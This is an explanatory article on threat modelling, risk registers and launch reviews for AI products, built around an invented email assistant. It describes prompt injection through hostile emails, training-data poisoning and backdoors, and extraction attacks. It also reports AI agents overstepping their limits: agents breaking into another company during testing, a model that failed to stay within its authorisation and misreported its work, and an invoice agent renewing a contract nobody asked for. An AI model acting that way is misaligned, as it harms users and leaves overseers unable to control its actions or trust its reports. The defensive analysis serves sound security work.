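# Threat modelling, risk registers and executive review before AI product launches

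## What are a launch review, a threat model and a risk register?

A launch review is the set of checks and approvals that a model or product must pass before a company releases it. The practice comes from ordinary software. Engineers build a threat model to work out what could go wrong, then record what they find in a risk register, with a named person responsible for each entry. People with enough authority then decide whether to release the product.

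A threat model is a structured account of what a team is building, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether that is enough. This definition follows four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners. The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, leaves out "enough" in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). The longer wording suits a launch better, since nobody who signs off a release can claim to have found everything that could go wrong.

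People also use "threat model" more loosely. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008), who then ran the company's threat modelling, distinguishes asking "what's your threat model?", meaning what a product has to withstand, from asking to see the analysis of a design. A launch review needs the analysis, because a team can answer the first question in a sentence (a thief who has the laptop, say, but not a foreign government) without having analysed the design.

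A risk register is a maintained record of risks, each with a rating, an owner, a treatment and a status. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry, *Risk Register*. One is very general, "a repository of risk information". The other is more useful here because it covers both the risks that an organisation plans to remove and the ones it has accepted. Accepted risks therefore stay on the register, where somebody can look at them again when circumstances change.

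Findings from the threat model are recorded in the risk register, and executives base the launch decision on what the register contains at the time. Some findings are launch blockers, which the team must fix or someone must formally accept before release. Formal acceptance, usually called risk acceptance, is a recorded decision by a person with the authority to go ahead despite a known remaining risk. An obvious weakness of this process is that a threat nobody thinks of during threat modelling never enters the register, so executives will approve the launch without having considered it.

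### Risk terms: a laptop in a taxi

The terms in a risk register have fairly exact meanings, and an everyday example shows them better than software does. A sample register in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), includes the loss of a portable workstation that holds digital designs, for example when someone leaves it in a taxi.

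The threat is the event that could do harm, in this case the machine going missing and a stranger reading the designs. It can be an accident, such as a tired engineer losing the machine. The vulnerability is the condition that makes the threat possible, here an unencrypted disk. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and impact is how much damage it would do. The sample register uses made-up figures of 0.8 for likelihood and 0.7 for impact, and multiplies them to get what the NIST report calls an exposure of 56 per cent. This figure is useful for ranking entries against each other, but it isn't the probability of any particular event.

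The same register lists the theft of a PC from the reception area. Its likelihood is almost as high, at 0.75, but its impact is only 0.1, presumably because a reception PC holds little that matters, so the exposure is 7.5 per cent. The imaginary company accepts that risk and spends nothing on it, while it plans to spend $275,000 on the workstation.

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. To protect the workstation, the company pays for disk encryption, remote tracking and backups. An engineer could still leave it in a taxi, so these safeguards mostly reduce the impact of a loss. Whoever finds the machine can't read the designs on it, and the company can restore the files. The company would still lose the workstation and perhaps an afternoon's work, and that possible loss is the residual risk.

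Quinn and colleagues mostly write of "current risk", the risk with existing measures in place, rather than inherent risk, because an organisation has usually taken at least small steps already. Organisations choose for themselves which kind of risk to record, so an executive who hears that a risk is "moderate" has to ask whether it is moderate today or will become moderate only after the team installs, for example, an encryption system that it has not yet bought.

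### From STRIDE to machine learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from Microsoft. In April 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked every Microsoft product team to search its designs for six types of threat, from spoofing a user's identity to gaining privileges the user should not have. Their initials spell STRIDE. The paper counted any potential harmful occurrence as a threat, "malicious or otherwise", and used "attack" only for an intruder's deliberate act. It appeared in an internal journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read it for more than a decade, although books by Microsoft authors described versions of the method from 2001.

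The method then became part of a larger process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Microsoft traces the SDL to a January 2002 company directive on "Trustworthy Computing" and says it has been mandatory across the company since 2004. As Steve Lipner described it in Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, developers drew up threat models while they designed the software, ran tools that scan code for mistakes while they wrote it, and tested it in a concentrated "security push". Before release, a team independent of the developers carried out a Final Security Review, the clearest precursor of the launch review.

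By 2008, according to Shostack, Microsoft had settled on four steps for threat modelling: draw the system, list the threats, decide on remedies and check the work. The drawing marked trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Named individuals had to sign off that the model included all the trust boundaries and matched what the team was building. Of the four permitted remedies, redesign was the most preferred and accepting the risk, in line with policy, was the least. An anonymous reviewer of Shostack's paper asked for evidence that these were the right approaches. Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

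In November 2019 Microsoft extended threat modelling to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) supplied questions and a list of attacks for security design reviews. They thought conventional security mattered more than ever, because an attacker who can break into the server has little need for a sophisticated attack on the model. But they also thought ordinary review would miss some threats, a point Microsoft's later guidance made more strongly.

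The main reason is that a model learns its behaviour in training, whereas people write the behaviour of ordinary software as code. If a conventional program deletes a file, a reviewer can find the line that tells it to, but no line in a language model states how it will respond to a particular email. A tool that scans code can check the software around the model, but not the learned behaviour. Attackers can also target the training data. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a login system whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Anyone who has the picture can then get in, and a reviewer who reads the login code will find nothing wrong with it.

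Language models add their own difficulties. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* stresses that the same input can produce different outputs, so passing a test once proves less than it would for ordinary software. A language model also receives data and instructions in one stream, so it may follow instructions contained in outside text, which a conventional program would treat as data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

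The other reason is that security engineers and data scientists typically do not have the same skills, as Marshall and colleagues observed. A security engineer who can trace every route by which data enters a system may not know what a poisoned training set looks like, while a data scientist may be able to spot the odd examples in the data without having asked who would want to put them there. The 2019 guidance was meant to let them hold a structured conversation without either having to learn the other's profession.

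How much of this was new is debatable. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack was puzzled that the guidance told readers to change how they viewed trust boundaries, because the source of the training data seemed to him to be one more boundary to draw on the diagram. He also disputed a scenario from a companion Microsoft document, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a healthy scan as abnormal, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack objected that the attacker would need privileges to get the altered image back into the clinical store, and that altering the image is tampering, one of the original six threats. But he granted that analysts using STRIDE would probably not discover this kind of attack without special training.

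His other complaint was that so many of the guidance's questions were review questions that a reader might take threat modelling for something a security adviser does at the end of a project, just before it goes live. He wanted the same questions asked early and in the future tense, such as "How *will* you know if someone has tampered with your data?" A launch review necessarily comes late, so it works best as a check on a threat model that the team has kept up since the design stage, when the design was still easy to change.

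Microsoft's recent guidance sometimes overstates how much threat modelling for AI differs from earlier practice. In its 2026 article on the subject, Microsoft claims that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove risks completely, while AI systems always leave some behind. But the 2008 method already officially allowed teams to accept a risk, and Microsoft warned in older SDL documentation that any software can ship with unknown security or privacy problems despite everyone's best efforts. The difference is probably one of degree. An engineer who finds a missing permission check can add it and show that the flaw is fixed. Retraining a model or adding a filter may make a bad response rarer without showing that it can no longer happen, so more entries in the register will end as residual risks that somebody has to accept.

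### Models, products and kinds of harm

The mail assistant is an invented product used here as an example. It is an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. It reads its user's email and the web, and it can send messages.

Releasing the mail assistant is different from releasing the model inside it. A model takes in text or images and produces output, but it cannot send an email by itself. The product adds the company's instructions, a memory, a connection to the mailbox, permission to send, and perhaps a screen where the user confirms each message. Microsoft lists prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, stored memory and connections to outside services as ways unsafe input can reach an AI system. Most of these exist only once someone has built a product.

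A company that releases a model for others to build on has to ask what people could do with it in products the company has never seen. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put a new front end on a model and use it to cause harm. A company that releases the mail assistant can test a narrower question, which is what happens when this model, with these permissions, opens a hostile email. Showing that the model is safe does not show that the product is safe, because failures in AI systems often occur where components join rather than inside any single one, according to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*. The model and the product often come from different companies, and the firm that builds the mail assistant may have had no part in training the model.

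The mail assistant can also do harm in several ways, which call for different remedies. Security covers attacks on the system. For example, a stranger sends the user a message containing a sentence that tells the assistant to forward last month's invoices to another address, and the model obeys the sentence instead of just reading it. This is called prompt injection, and it harms the user. Misuse is when the user harms other people, for example by having the assistant write to a thousand pensioners in the name of their bank. The model itself can behave harmfully without anyone intending it, as when the assistant confuses two contacts called Anna and sends one of them the other's salary.

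Tighter permissions may limit the damage from the stranger's message, but they won't stop a paying customer from using the product's normal features for fraud. A filter that blocks requests for fake bank letters won't prevent a message from going to the wrong Anna. To catch that mistake, the company might show the user each recipient before a message goes out.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks include effects on the labour market, which a review of a single product could do little about. Their list has no separate heading for attacks on the AI system, where a security team would begin. The meaning of "misuse" also varies. In Microsoft's usage, it can describe an adversary who tricks an agent into misusing its tools, which is a security problem in the sense above, and "accidental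 misuse" can mean a user who trusts a wrong answer too readily. Two teams that both report having "covered misuse" may therefore have looked for quite different problems.

Privacy is relevant to all of this because a stolen invoice and a misdirected salary both expose personal information. The 2019 guidance lists an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Marshall and colleagues call this a privacy issue, not a security issue, and say privacy staff should respond to it, but they include it in the security document because the two fields overlap. In a launch review, the same finding may therefore come up in the security discussion and be assigned to a privacy owner in the register.

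## How does an AI product get from proposal to launch approval?

A launch usually begins with a form. The team that wants to release the mail assistant writes down what it is for, which model it uses, whose data it reads and what it can do without asking the user. The answers determine which specialists examine it. Specialist reviews and testing come next, then fixes and a decision. The company normally releases an approved product to a small group of users first and watches how it behaves. Teams often have to go back a step, for example when a fix fails its test.

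Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published enough to show how these stages work, though nearly all of it is their own account of themselves.

### Intake and sorting by risk

Microsoft gives the most detail about intake. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, an employee planning a release answers a few factual questions, and an automated system then assigns the product requirements that suit its risk. Employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. Senior reviewers could not study that many products closely, so it is important to sort them correctly.

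Factual questions suit an intake form because the person filling it in is rarely a risk expert and usually wants to launch. An engineer can reliably say whether the mail assistant can send messages outside the company, but is less likely to answer "Is this product high risk?" reliably. Intake can still fail if an answer is wrong or goes out of date, as when a team declares a tool that only drafts emails and adds a send button a month later. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the sorting but gives no error rate.

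At this stage, the team should also write down what the product must never do, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends. For the mail assistant, one rule might be that it must never follow an instruction in one message to forward another. Testers then have specific rules to try to make the product break.

Some proposals stop at this stage. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses" and updates them periodically, according to the company's answers in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which AI companies describe their own practices. Under Microsoft's rules for deploying other firms' AI applications, a use in a restricted category cannot go ahead.

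Other proposals go to closer review. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews any product whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For example, a system that decides who gets healthcare first would qualify. The programme has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026.

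Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, a product very similar to the mail assistant, through a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities. Cowork works inside a user's Microsoft 365 account, where it can send emails with attachments and manage a calendar. More than 30 per cent of the programme's cases that year involved agents or similar features, so Microsoft's reviewers seem to treat the ability to act as a reason for scrutiny in itself. That is sensible, since a rule based only on a product's purpose would exempt the mail assistant as an office tool. Even the existing criteria, read literally, might not cover it, because it answers emails about meetings and invoices and nobody's access to healthcare depends on it.

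Sorting rules can only cover risks that somebody has already written down. In 2025 Microsoft set up a separate Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policies might not yet cover, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer.

### Specialist reviews

For the mail assistant, a security engineer reads the threat model and works out what an attacker could reach by sending the user an email. A privacy specialist asks what the product stores, including messages from people who wrote to the user and never agreed to have an AI read them. Safety staff look at fraud and other misuse, and at harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Lawyers check which rules apply in each country where the company plans to sell the product. Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its internal standard for responsible AI.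 Each reviewer's written findings go into the risk register, each with an owner, and a serious finding becomes a launch blocker.

It helps if the specialists use the same categories. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a single list of risks, covering safety, privacy, security and accountability, that the company uses to work out which ones matter for a given launch. Microsoft keeps a similar catalogue of dozens of risks and links it to the severity levels it uses for reported vulnerabilities. A flaw that a reviewer finds can then get the same rating as one that a customer later reports, so the company can see more easily whether its earlier review was too lenient.

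Like Shostack, Majumdar and colleagues object to reviews that start late, and they criticise AI companies for testing systems only after building them. If a privacy specialist first objects to the mail assistant's memory a week before launch, the team is more likely to argue that the risk is acceptable than to remove the feature.

### Testing and fixes

Product teams run many of the tests themselves, while central teams concentrate on riskier products. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company received nearly 2,500 cases for review over an overlapping twelve months. Most of those products presumably launched without red team testing and relied on their developers' own tests and on automated measurement.

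Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, describes how the team used test results to improve its safeguards. The team first tested the model without filters and confirmed that some prompts could produce harmful pictures, which gave a rough idea of the inherent risk. It then turned on filters for prompts and images, tested the combination with its own set of difficult prompts, and added detectors for borderline cases. After testing on a public benchmark, the team examined child safety separately and found that the model could draw children even when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

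Microsoft discloses less about Cowork. Reviewers named four main risks: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. The product team built its own tests for them. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it doesn't say higher than what, or how often an attack still worked, which anyone about to give an agent access to a mailbox would want to know.

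Agents also need tests that last longer than one message. In a November 2026 research paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops (reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The mail assistant might ignore an instruction to forward an invoice when it appears in one email, but obey it when a third email refers to the request as already agreed. Google has built a closed copy of the kinds of websites and attacks an agent might meet, so that it can try such sequences without exposing the public web to a misbehaving agent (Google, *Progress Report*, 2026).

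One fix for Cowork required the user to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the user had already given permission in the original instructions. The exception is reasonable because it spares users from confirming the same thing twice. But if the mail assistant had the same rule, an attacker would try to exploit the exception first. A user who tells the assistant to "answer everything from this morning" has arguably also approved a reply to the hostile email.

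Google uses a second model to check each action that Chrome's AI agent proposes and block any that doesn't match what the user wanted. Payments and social media posts still need the user's confirmation.

Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They consider red teaming without these steps to be only a performance. Retesting matters for the mail assistant because a user who sees a confirmation screen forty times in a morning will probably stop reading it. A test that only confirms that the screen appears will miss this.

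### The decision

Whoever decides on the launch should have the risk register, the test results and a list of unresolved issues. They can approve the mail assistant, approve it with conditions (such as no automatic sending in the first release), send it back or refuse it. The record of the decision should name each accepted risk and the person who accepted it.

Microsoft has a similar requirement when it deploys another company's AI application. The team has to document the residual risk and its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) divides risks into those within the company's tolerance, those that need mitigation, and those above its tolerance. Risks above its tolerance call for a redesign, escalation or dropping the plan.

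In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to the user. Jain also described a trade-off, because the company wants a model both to keep going when it meets an obstacle and to stay within its limits. A mail assistant built on a model that favours persistence might finish more of its user's errands but also send messages the user didn't want sent.

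### Staged release and monitoring

Companies seldom release even an approved product to everyone at once. Google starts with its own staff, moves on to trusted outside testers and then opens the product to a small share of users. It adds countries and languages in phases and does extra testing before it lets anyone under 18 use a product. Microsoft offered Cowork through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It first released Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' health records, only to selected US adults because they matched the people it had studied before the launch.

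A staged release protects people only if someone will act on what the first stage reveals. The team responsible for the agent that answers customers' questions on Microsoft's websites halts deployment if automated safety test results fall below a set standard. The mail assistant's team could agree on a similar rule before launch, such as stopping the expansion after one confirmed case of the assistant sending private mail to an attacker.

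After launch, the product team and security staff take over, and their main documents are logs and incident reports. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. The company has written standard procedures for 13 types of incident, so that its product, legal and security staff do not have to work out their roles during an emergency.

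Logs need testing before launch, like any other part of the product. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, the central record of what users and administrators do. Microsoft could check whether customers had been harmed only because a separate logging system had captured the activity. It searched more than 90 million log entries and says it found no evidence of harm. It also repaired the audit log.

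### When the product changes

Suppose that three months after launch the mail assistant's team replaces its model with a newer one. The screens and permissions stay the same, but the new model may handle a hostile email differently, and the team can infer little about it from the old test results. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or a new version can change a system's behaviour, so earlier risk scores may need checking again. It says it may repeat red teaming when infrastructure, application code or threats change, but this wording doesn't commit it to doing so.

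After launch, Google runs regression tests, repeating earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. It also checks whether a risk known from one product has appeared in others. For instance, if testers find that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation works on one Google product, it makes sense to try it on every other product that reads calendars.

When Microsoft replaced MAI-Image-1 with MAI-Image-2, the team kept the same safety filters but still reviewed more than 2,000 new images by hand. It assessed the risk as low and similar to the first version's. Microsoft then ran further evaluations before offering the new model to outside developers, and added more safeguards for its own Bing Image Creator. New capabilities can also prompt a review. One team took capabilities such as memory through Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process, according to the web page for the company's *Responsible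 AI Transparency Report*.

Companies have to decide which changes need a full review, because reviewing every small edit to a product's instructions would halt development. But if they review only officially announced launches, a series of minor updates can turn a product into something quite different without review. One workable rule would be to repeat the automated tests after every change and send the product back to intake whenever an answer on the original form is no longer true. A new model, permission to delete messages or a connection to the user's bank would require a new intake, but a faster font renderer would not.

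### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI disclose

The three companies tie their reviews to different events. Google treats the release of a model and the release of an application as separate launches. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, approves models. Applications go through central expert risk reviews, forums for particular kinds of product, and what Google calls launch infrastructure. A new Gemini model and an email feature that uses it would therefore get separate reviews, which makes sense because a safe model does not guarantee a safe product.

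Microsoft reviews generative AI models, platforms and features before release, with closer attention to sensitive uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* said that these reviews had covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release in its own Phi series. In its 2026 account of the release stage, the company does not say who makes the final decision on an individual launch, or how many launches its reviewers delayed or refused. Its senior Responsible AI Council holds oversight meetings quarterly, so it is unlikely to vote on every case.

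OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes three stages of use for a model: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

| Company | What triggers a review | Who reviews | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Release of a model or an application | Launch Review forum for models; central experts and product forums for applications | Launch Review forum for models; no single body named for applications | Progress reports, model cards, a report on Gemini 3's severe risks |
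| Microsoft | Release of a generative AI model, platform or feature; closer review for sensitive uses | Product teams, assessment teams, Office of Responsible AI, AI Red Team for some products | Assessment teams check results at release; final approver not named | Yearly report with review counts and case studies; cards for models and applications |
| OpenAI | Move from research to internal use, or from internal to external use | Safety review; Safety Advisory Group may take part | OpenAI, with possible oversight by a board committee | Descriptions of its safety frameworks; system cards for models |

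OpenAI's review before internal deployment may matter more than it sounds, because a model that misbehaves at that stage could do damage before any customer has seen it. During research, models run in closed environments, and OpenAI says it believes frontier training should have no live internet access. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post on the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during testing in July 2026.

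OpenAI's wording on who decides is vague. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording doesn't specify which models those bodies have to see.

OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, so its current safety cases are probably early versions.

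### What outsiders can confirm

Customers could tell that Cowork reached the Frontier programme before general release, and anyone can read a model card, but outsiders cannot see whether the reviewers understood the threat model or whether the people who approved the launch read the test results. The answers that Google and OpenAI gave in 2025 appear on an OECD website, but that does not mean the OECD checked them.

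Independent organisations test some models. Google says it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from firms including Apollo Research. Microsoft says it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but a good result doesn't prove that the company's review works, since the model might have passed without it. Kumari reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

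OpenAI has gone somewhat further since November 2026, when it agreed to let four organisations study its models and systems from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each study needs, and can talk to the researchers responsible. California sued the company the same week as the agreement. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

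The terms limit what the public will learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These first assessments cover training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how OpenAI decides to release a product to the public.

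## How is a threat model of an AI product made?

To make a threat model of the mail assistant, its team draws the product, lists what could go wrong, decides what to do about each threat and checks the work. These steps answer the four questions behind the definition of a threat model. People often quote the first as "What are we building?", but Shostack prefers "What are we working on?" because "building" implies that the team must analyse everything, including finished parts that are hard to change. The two questions mean nearly the same for a first launch, but the difference matters when the team later adds access to the user's calendar and can limit the analysis to whatever that addition affects.

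Shostack also thinks each team should concentrate on threats to its own part of a system, since those are the ones it can fix. He acknowledges that some practitioners worry about "compositional threats", which show up only when somebody looks at the whole system, but he argues that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings a team can act on. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, likewise recommends starting with separate components.

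Analysing the mail assistant's parts separately can miss its worst leak, which needs both the mail reader and the sending tool. Engineers who examine either part alone find a program doing what it should. One person should therefore be responsible for the threat model of the whole assistant, even if separate teams analyse the parts.

### Drawing the mail assistant

A data-flow diagram shows where data enters a system, which programs handle it, where they store it and where it leaves. A whiteboard sketch is enough to start with.

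The mail assistant's diagram has the company's own software, which engineers call a harness, in the middle. The harness connects the model to its instructions, data and tools. The diagram shows the user, the model, the mailbox, web pages, the assistant's memory and the sending tool around it.

Suppose the user types "Deal with this morning's mail". The harness fetches the new messages from the mailbox. It adds notes from memory, such as the accountant's address, and may open web pages that the messages link to. It then combines all of this with the company's instructions into one long text and sends it to the model, which another firm runs. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to send a particular message to a particular address. In the first draft of the design, the harness carries out these requests without asking the user. Finally, the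 harness saves anything worth remembering and writes a log.

Next, the team marks the trust boundaries. One runs between the user and the harness, where the user logs in. Another runs between the harness and the web, since anyone can write a web page. A third should run between the harness and the mailbox, and the harness should treat every incoming message as untrusted, because strangers wrote much of what is in the mailbox. An engineer may mistakenly draw the mailbox on the trusted side because it belongs to the user.

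Private mail crosses another boundary when it goes to the firm that runs the model. The model's replies need checking when they come back, because a stranger's email may have influenced them. The team can trust a note in memory only if it knows where the note came from. The last boundary is at the tool that sends messages, because the company can't recall them once sent.

No part of the system can enforce a boundary inside the text that the model receives, between the user's request and the stranger's email. The harness can label the email as quoted material, but the model may still act on it. The team therefore has to put its strongest safeguards at the other boundaries, where ordinary software can reject a request regardless of the model's reasoning.

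### STRIDE, one category at a time

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) matches each STRIDE category to a security property that an attack would violate. An analyst can ask which properties a part of the diagram must have, and then what could violate them.

Spoofing violates authenticity. For example, a stranger emails the user under the boss's name and asks for last week's sales figures. If the harness passes only the display name to the model, the model cannot detect that the address is wrong. The harness should check the address and show the result to the user.

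Tampering violates integrity, the property that nobody has altered the data without permission. An attacker who breaks into the memory store could replace the accountant's address with their own, and the next batch of receipts would go to them. The team can restrict who may write to the store and have the assistant ask the user before using a changed address.

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. For example, a user might insist she never told the assistant to cancel an order, when the log shows only that a message came from her account. OpenAI recommends records that connect the person who started a task to the agent, the action and its effect, which would settle the dispute.

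Information disclosure violates confidentiality, for example when a bug puts one customer's stored notes into another customer's reply. The standard remedy is to give each customer a separate store and test whether one customer can read another's.

Denial of service makes a system unavailable or too expensive to run, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, the mail assistant might answer an automatic reply from another company's assistant, which then answers back. By morning, the two could have exchanged 9,000 messages and used up the user's sending allowance. A limit on replies per conversation would stop the exchange.

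Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that one should not have. For example, a calendar plug-in needs only to read meetings, but the harness runs it with the assistant's access token, a digital key that also opens the mailbox. An attacker who finds a flaw in the plug-in can then send mail. The plug-in should have its own token that can only read the calendar.

A full analysis produces many more threats than these six. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security researcher's account of his own small project, recommends looking for at least one threat in each category for every asset. That would make at least 42 for the seven parts on the mail assistant's diagram. Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 96 threats for the researcher's project, which only recognised pictures of huskies. Many were repetitive, and he says engineers often complain about the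 noise, but he valued the list because it included problems people sometimes overlook. He found repudiation especially easy to forget. In his own entry on it, he asked whether anyone could prove who had changed the model file, and he marked the threat "not mitigated".

### What analysts using STRIDE tend to miss

Most attacks on machine learning fit into STRIDE, but people disagree about where. For example, a perturbation attack alters an input slightly so that a model misreads it. Embrace The Red calls this spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix, while Marshall and colleagues compare one form of it to elevation of privilege. All of these classifications are defensible. In practice, an analyst can usually categorize an attack after hearing of it, but may not think of the attack from the category alone.

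This is true of prompt injection. Elevation of privilege is probably the nearest category, since a stranger who could previously only email the user gains the assistant's power to read and send mail. But an analyst who looks for a broken permission check won't find one, because no conventional control has failed. The user logged in properly, the token is valid, and the sending tool sent what the harness asked it to send.

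Poisoned training data is easy to overlook because the harm begins before the product runs. Suppose the mail assistant learns from users which messages to treat as unimportant. An attacker opens several thousand accounts and marks fraud warnings from a particular bank as unimportant. After the next round of training, the assistant hides those warnings from everybody. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a team trains on material from users. They recommend daily checks for unusual changes in the data and a way to return to an earlier version of the model. The mail assistant's team can do this for its own training, but not for the model it buys from another firm, where it depends on what the supplier discloses.

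In an extraction attack, someone recovers training data or copies the model. If the team trains on customers' mail, an attacker may be able to draw out parts of it with repeated questions. Even a single fact about the training data can be revealing. Marshall and colleagues cite research that predicted the main procedure a hospital patient had undergone from details such as age and gender. An attacker can also copy the model by sending it very many queries and training another model on the answers. Limiting the number of queries slows both attacks. No filter can completely remove the risk of the model revealing mail it was trained on, but the team can remove that risk by not training on customers' mail.

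Excessive permissions may cause harm without any attack. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that processing can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives three causes of what security specialists call excessive agency: too many functions, too much access and too much freedom to act alone. A version of the mail assistant that could delete messages, open ten years of archives and send replies overnight would have all three.

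### What the catalogues add

Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI, so a team doesn't have to think of every attack itself. The catalogues differ in age and starting point.

The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest for a product like the mail assistant. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because teams had no standard ways to detect it and relied on unchecked public data. Many of their examples concern systems that classify things, such as spam filters. Their questions about training data still apply, but a team that used only this guidance would spend too little time on what a model with access to a mailbox can do.

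Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, begins with assets such as training data or a finished model. For each asset, the team asks how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate and which STRIDE threat could cause it. Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants signed their sensor readings, so an attacker could not easily insert false ones. But the company later added the training labels on its own platform, where an attacker could swap them without invalidating any signatures. A reviewer who checked only whether the data was signed would have missed this threat.

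ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, starts from the techniques attackers use and arranges them by purpose. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 contains 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and grades each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades can help a team with 96 threats, and time to address only ten, decide which to address first. A technique that is only feasible today may still deserve attention if the product will be in use for years.

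MITRE has also begun to turn the catalogue into scripted attack scenarios that teams can run. The scenarios described in MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and they work with different models. In its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human supervision, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly. Blocking one of these techniques can stop several attacks.

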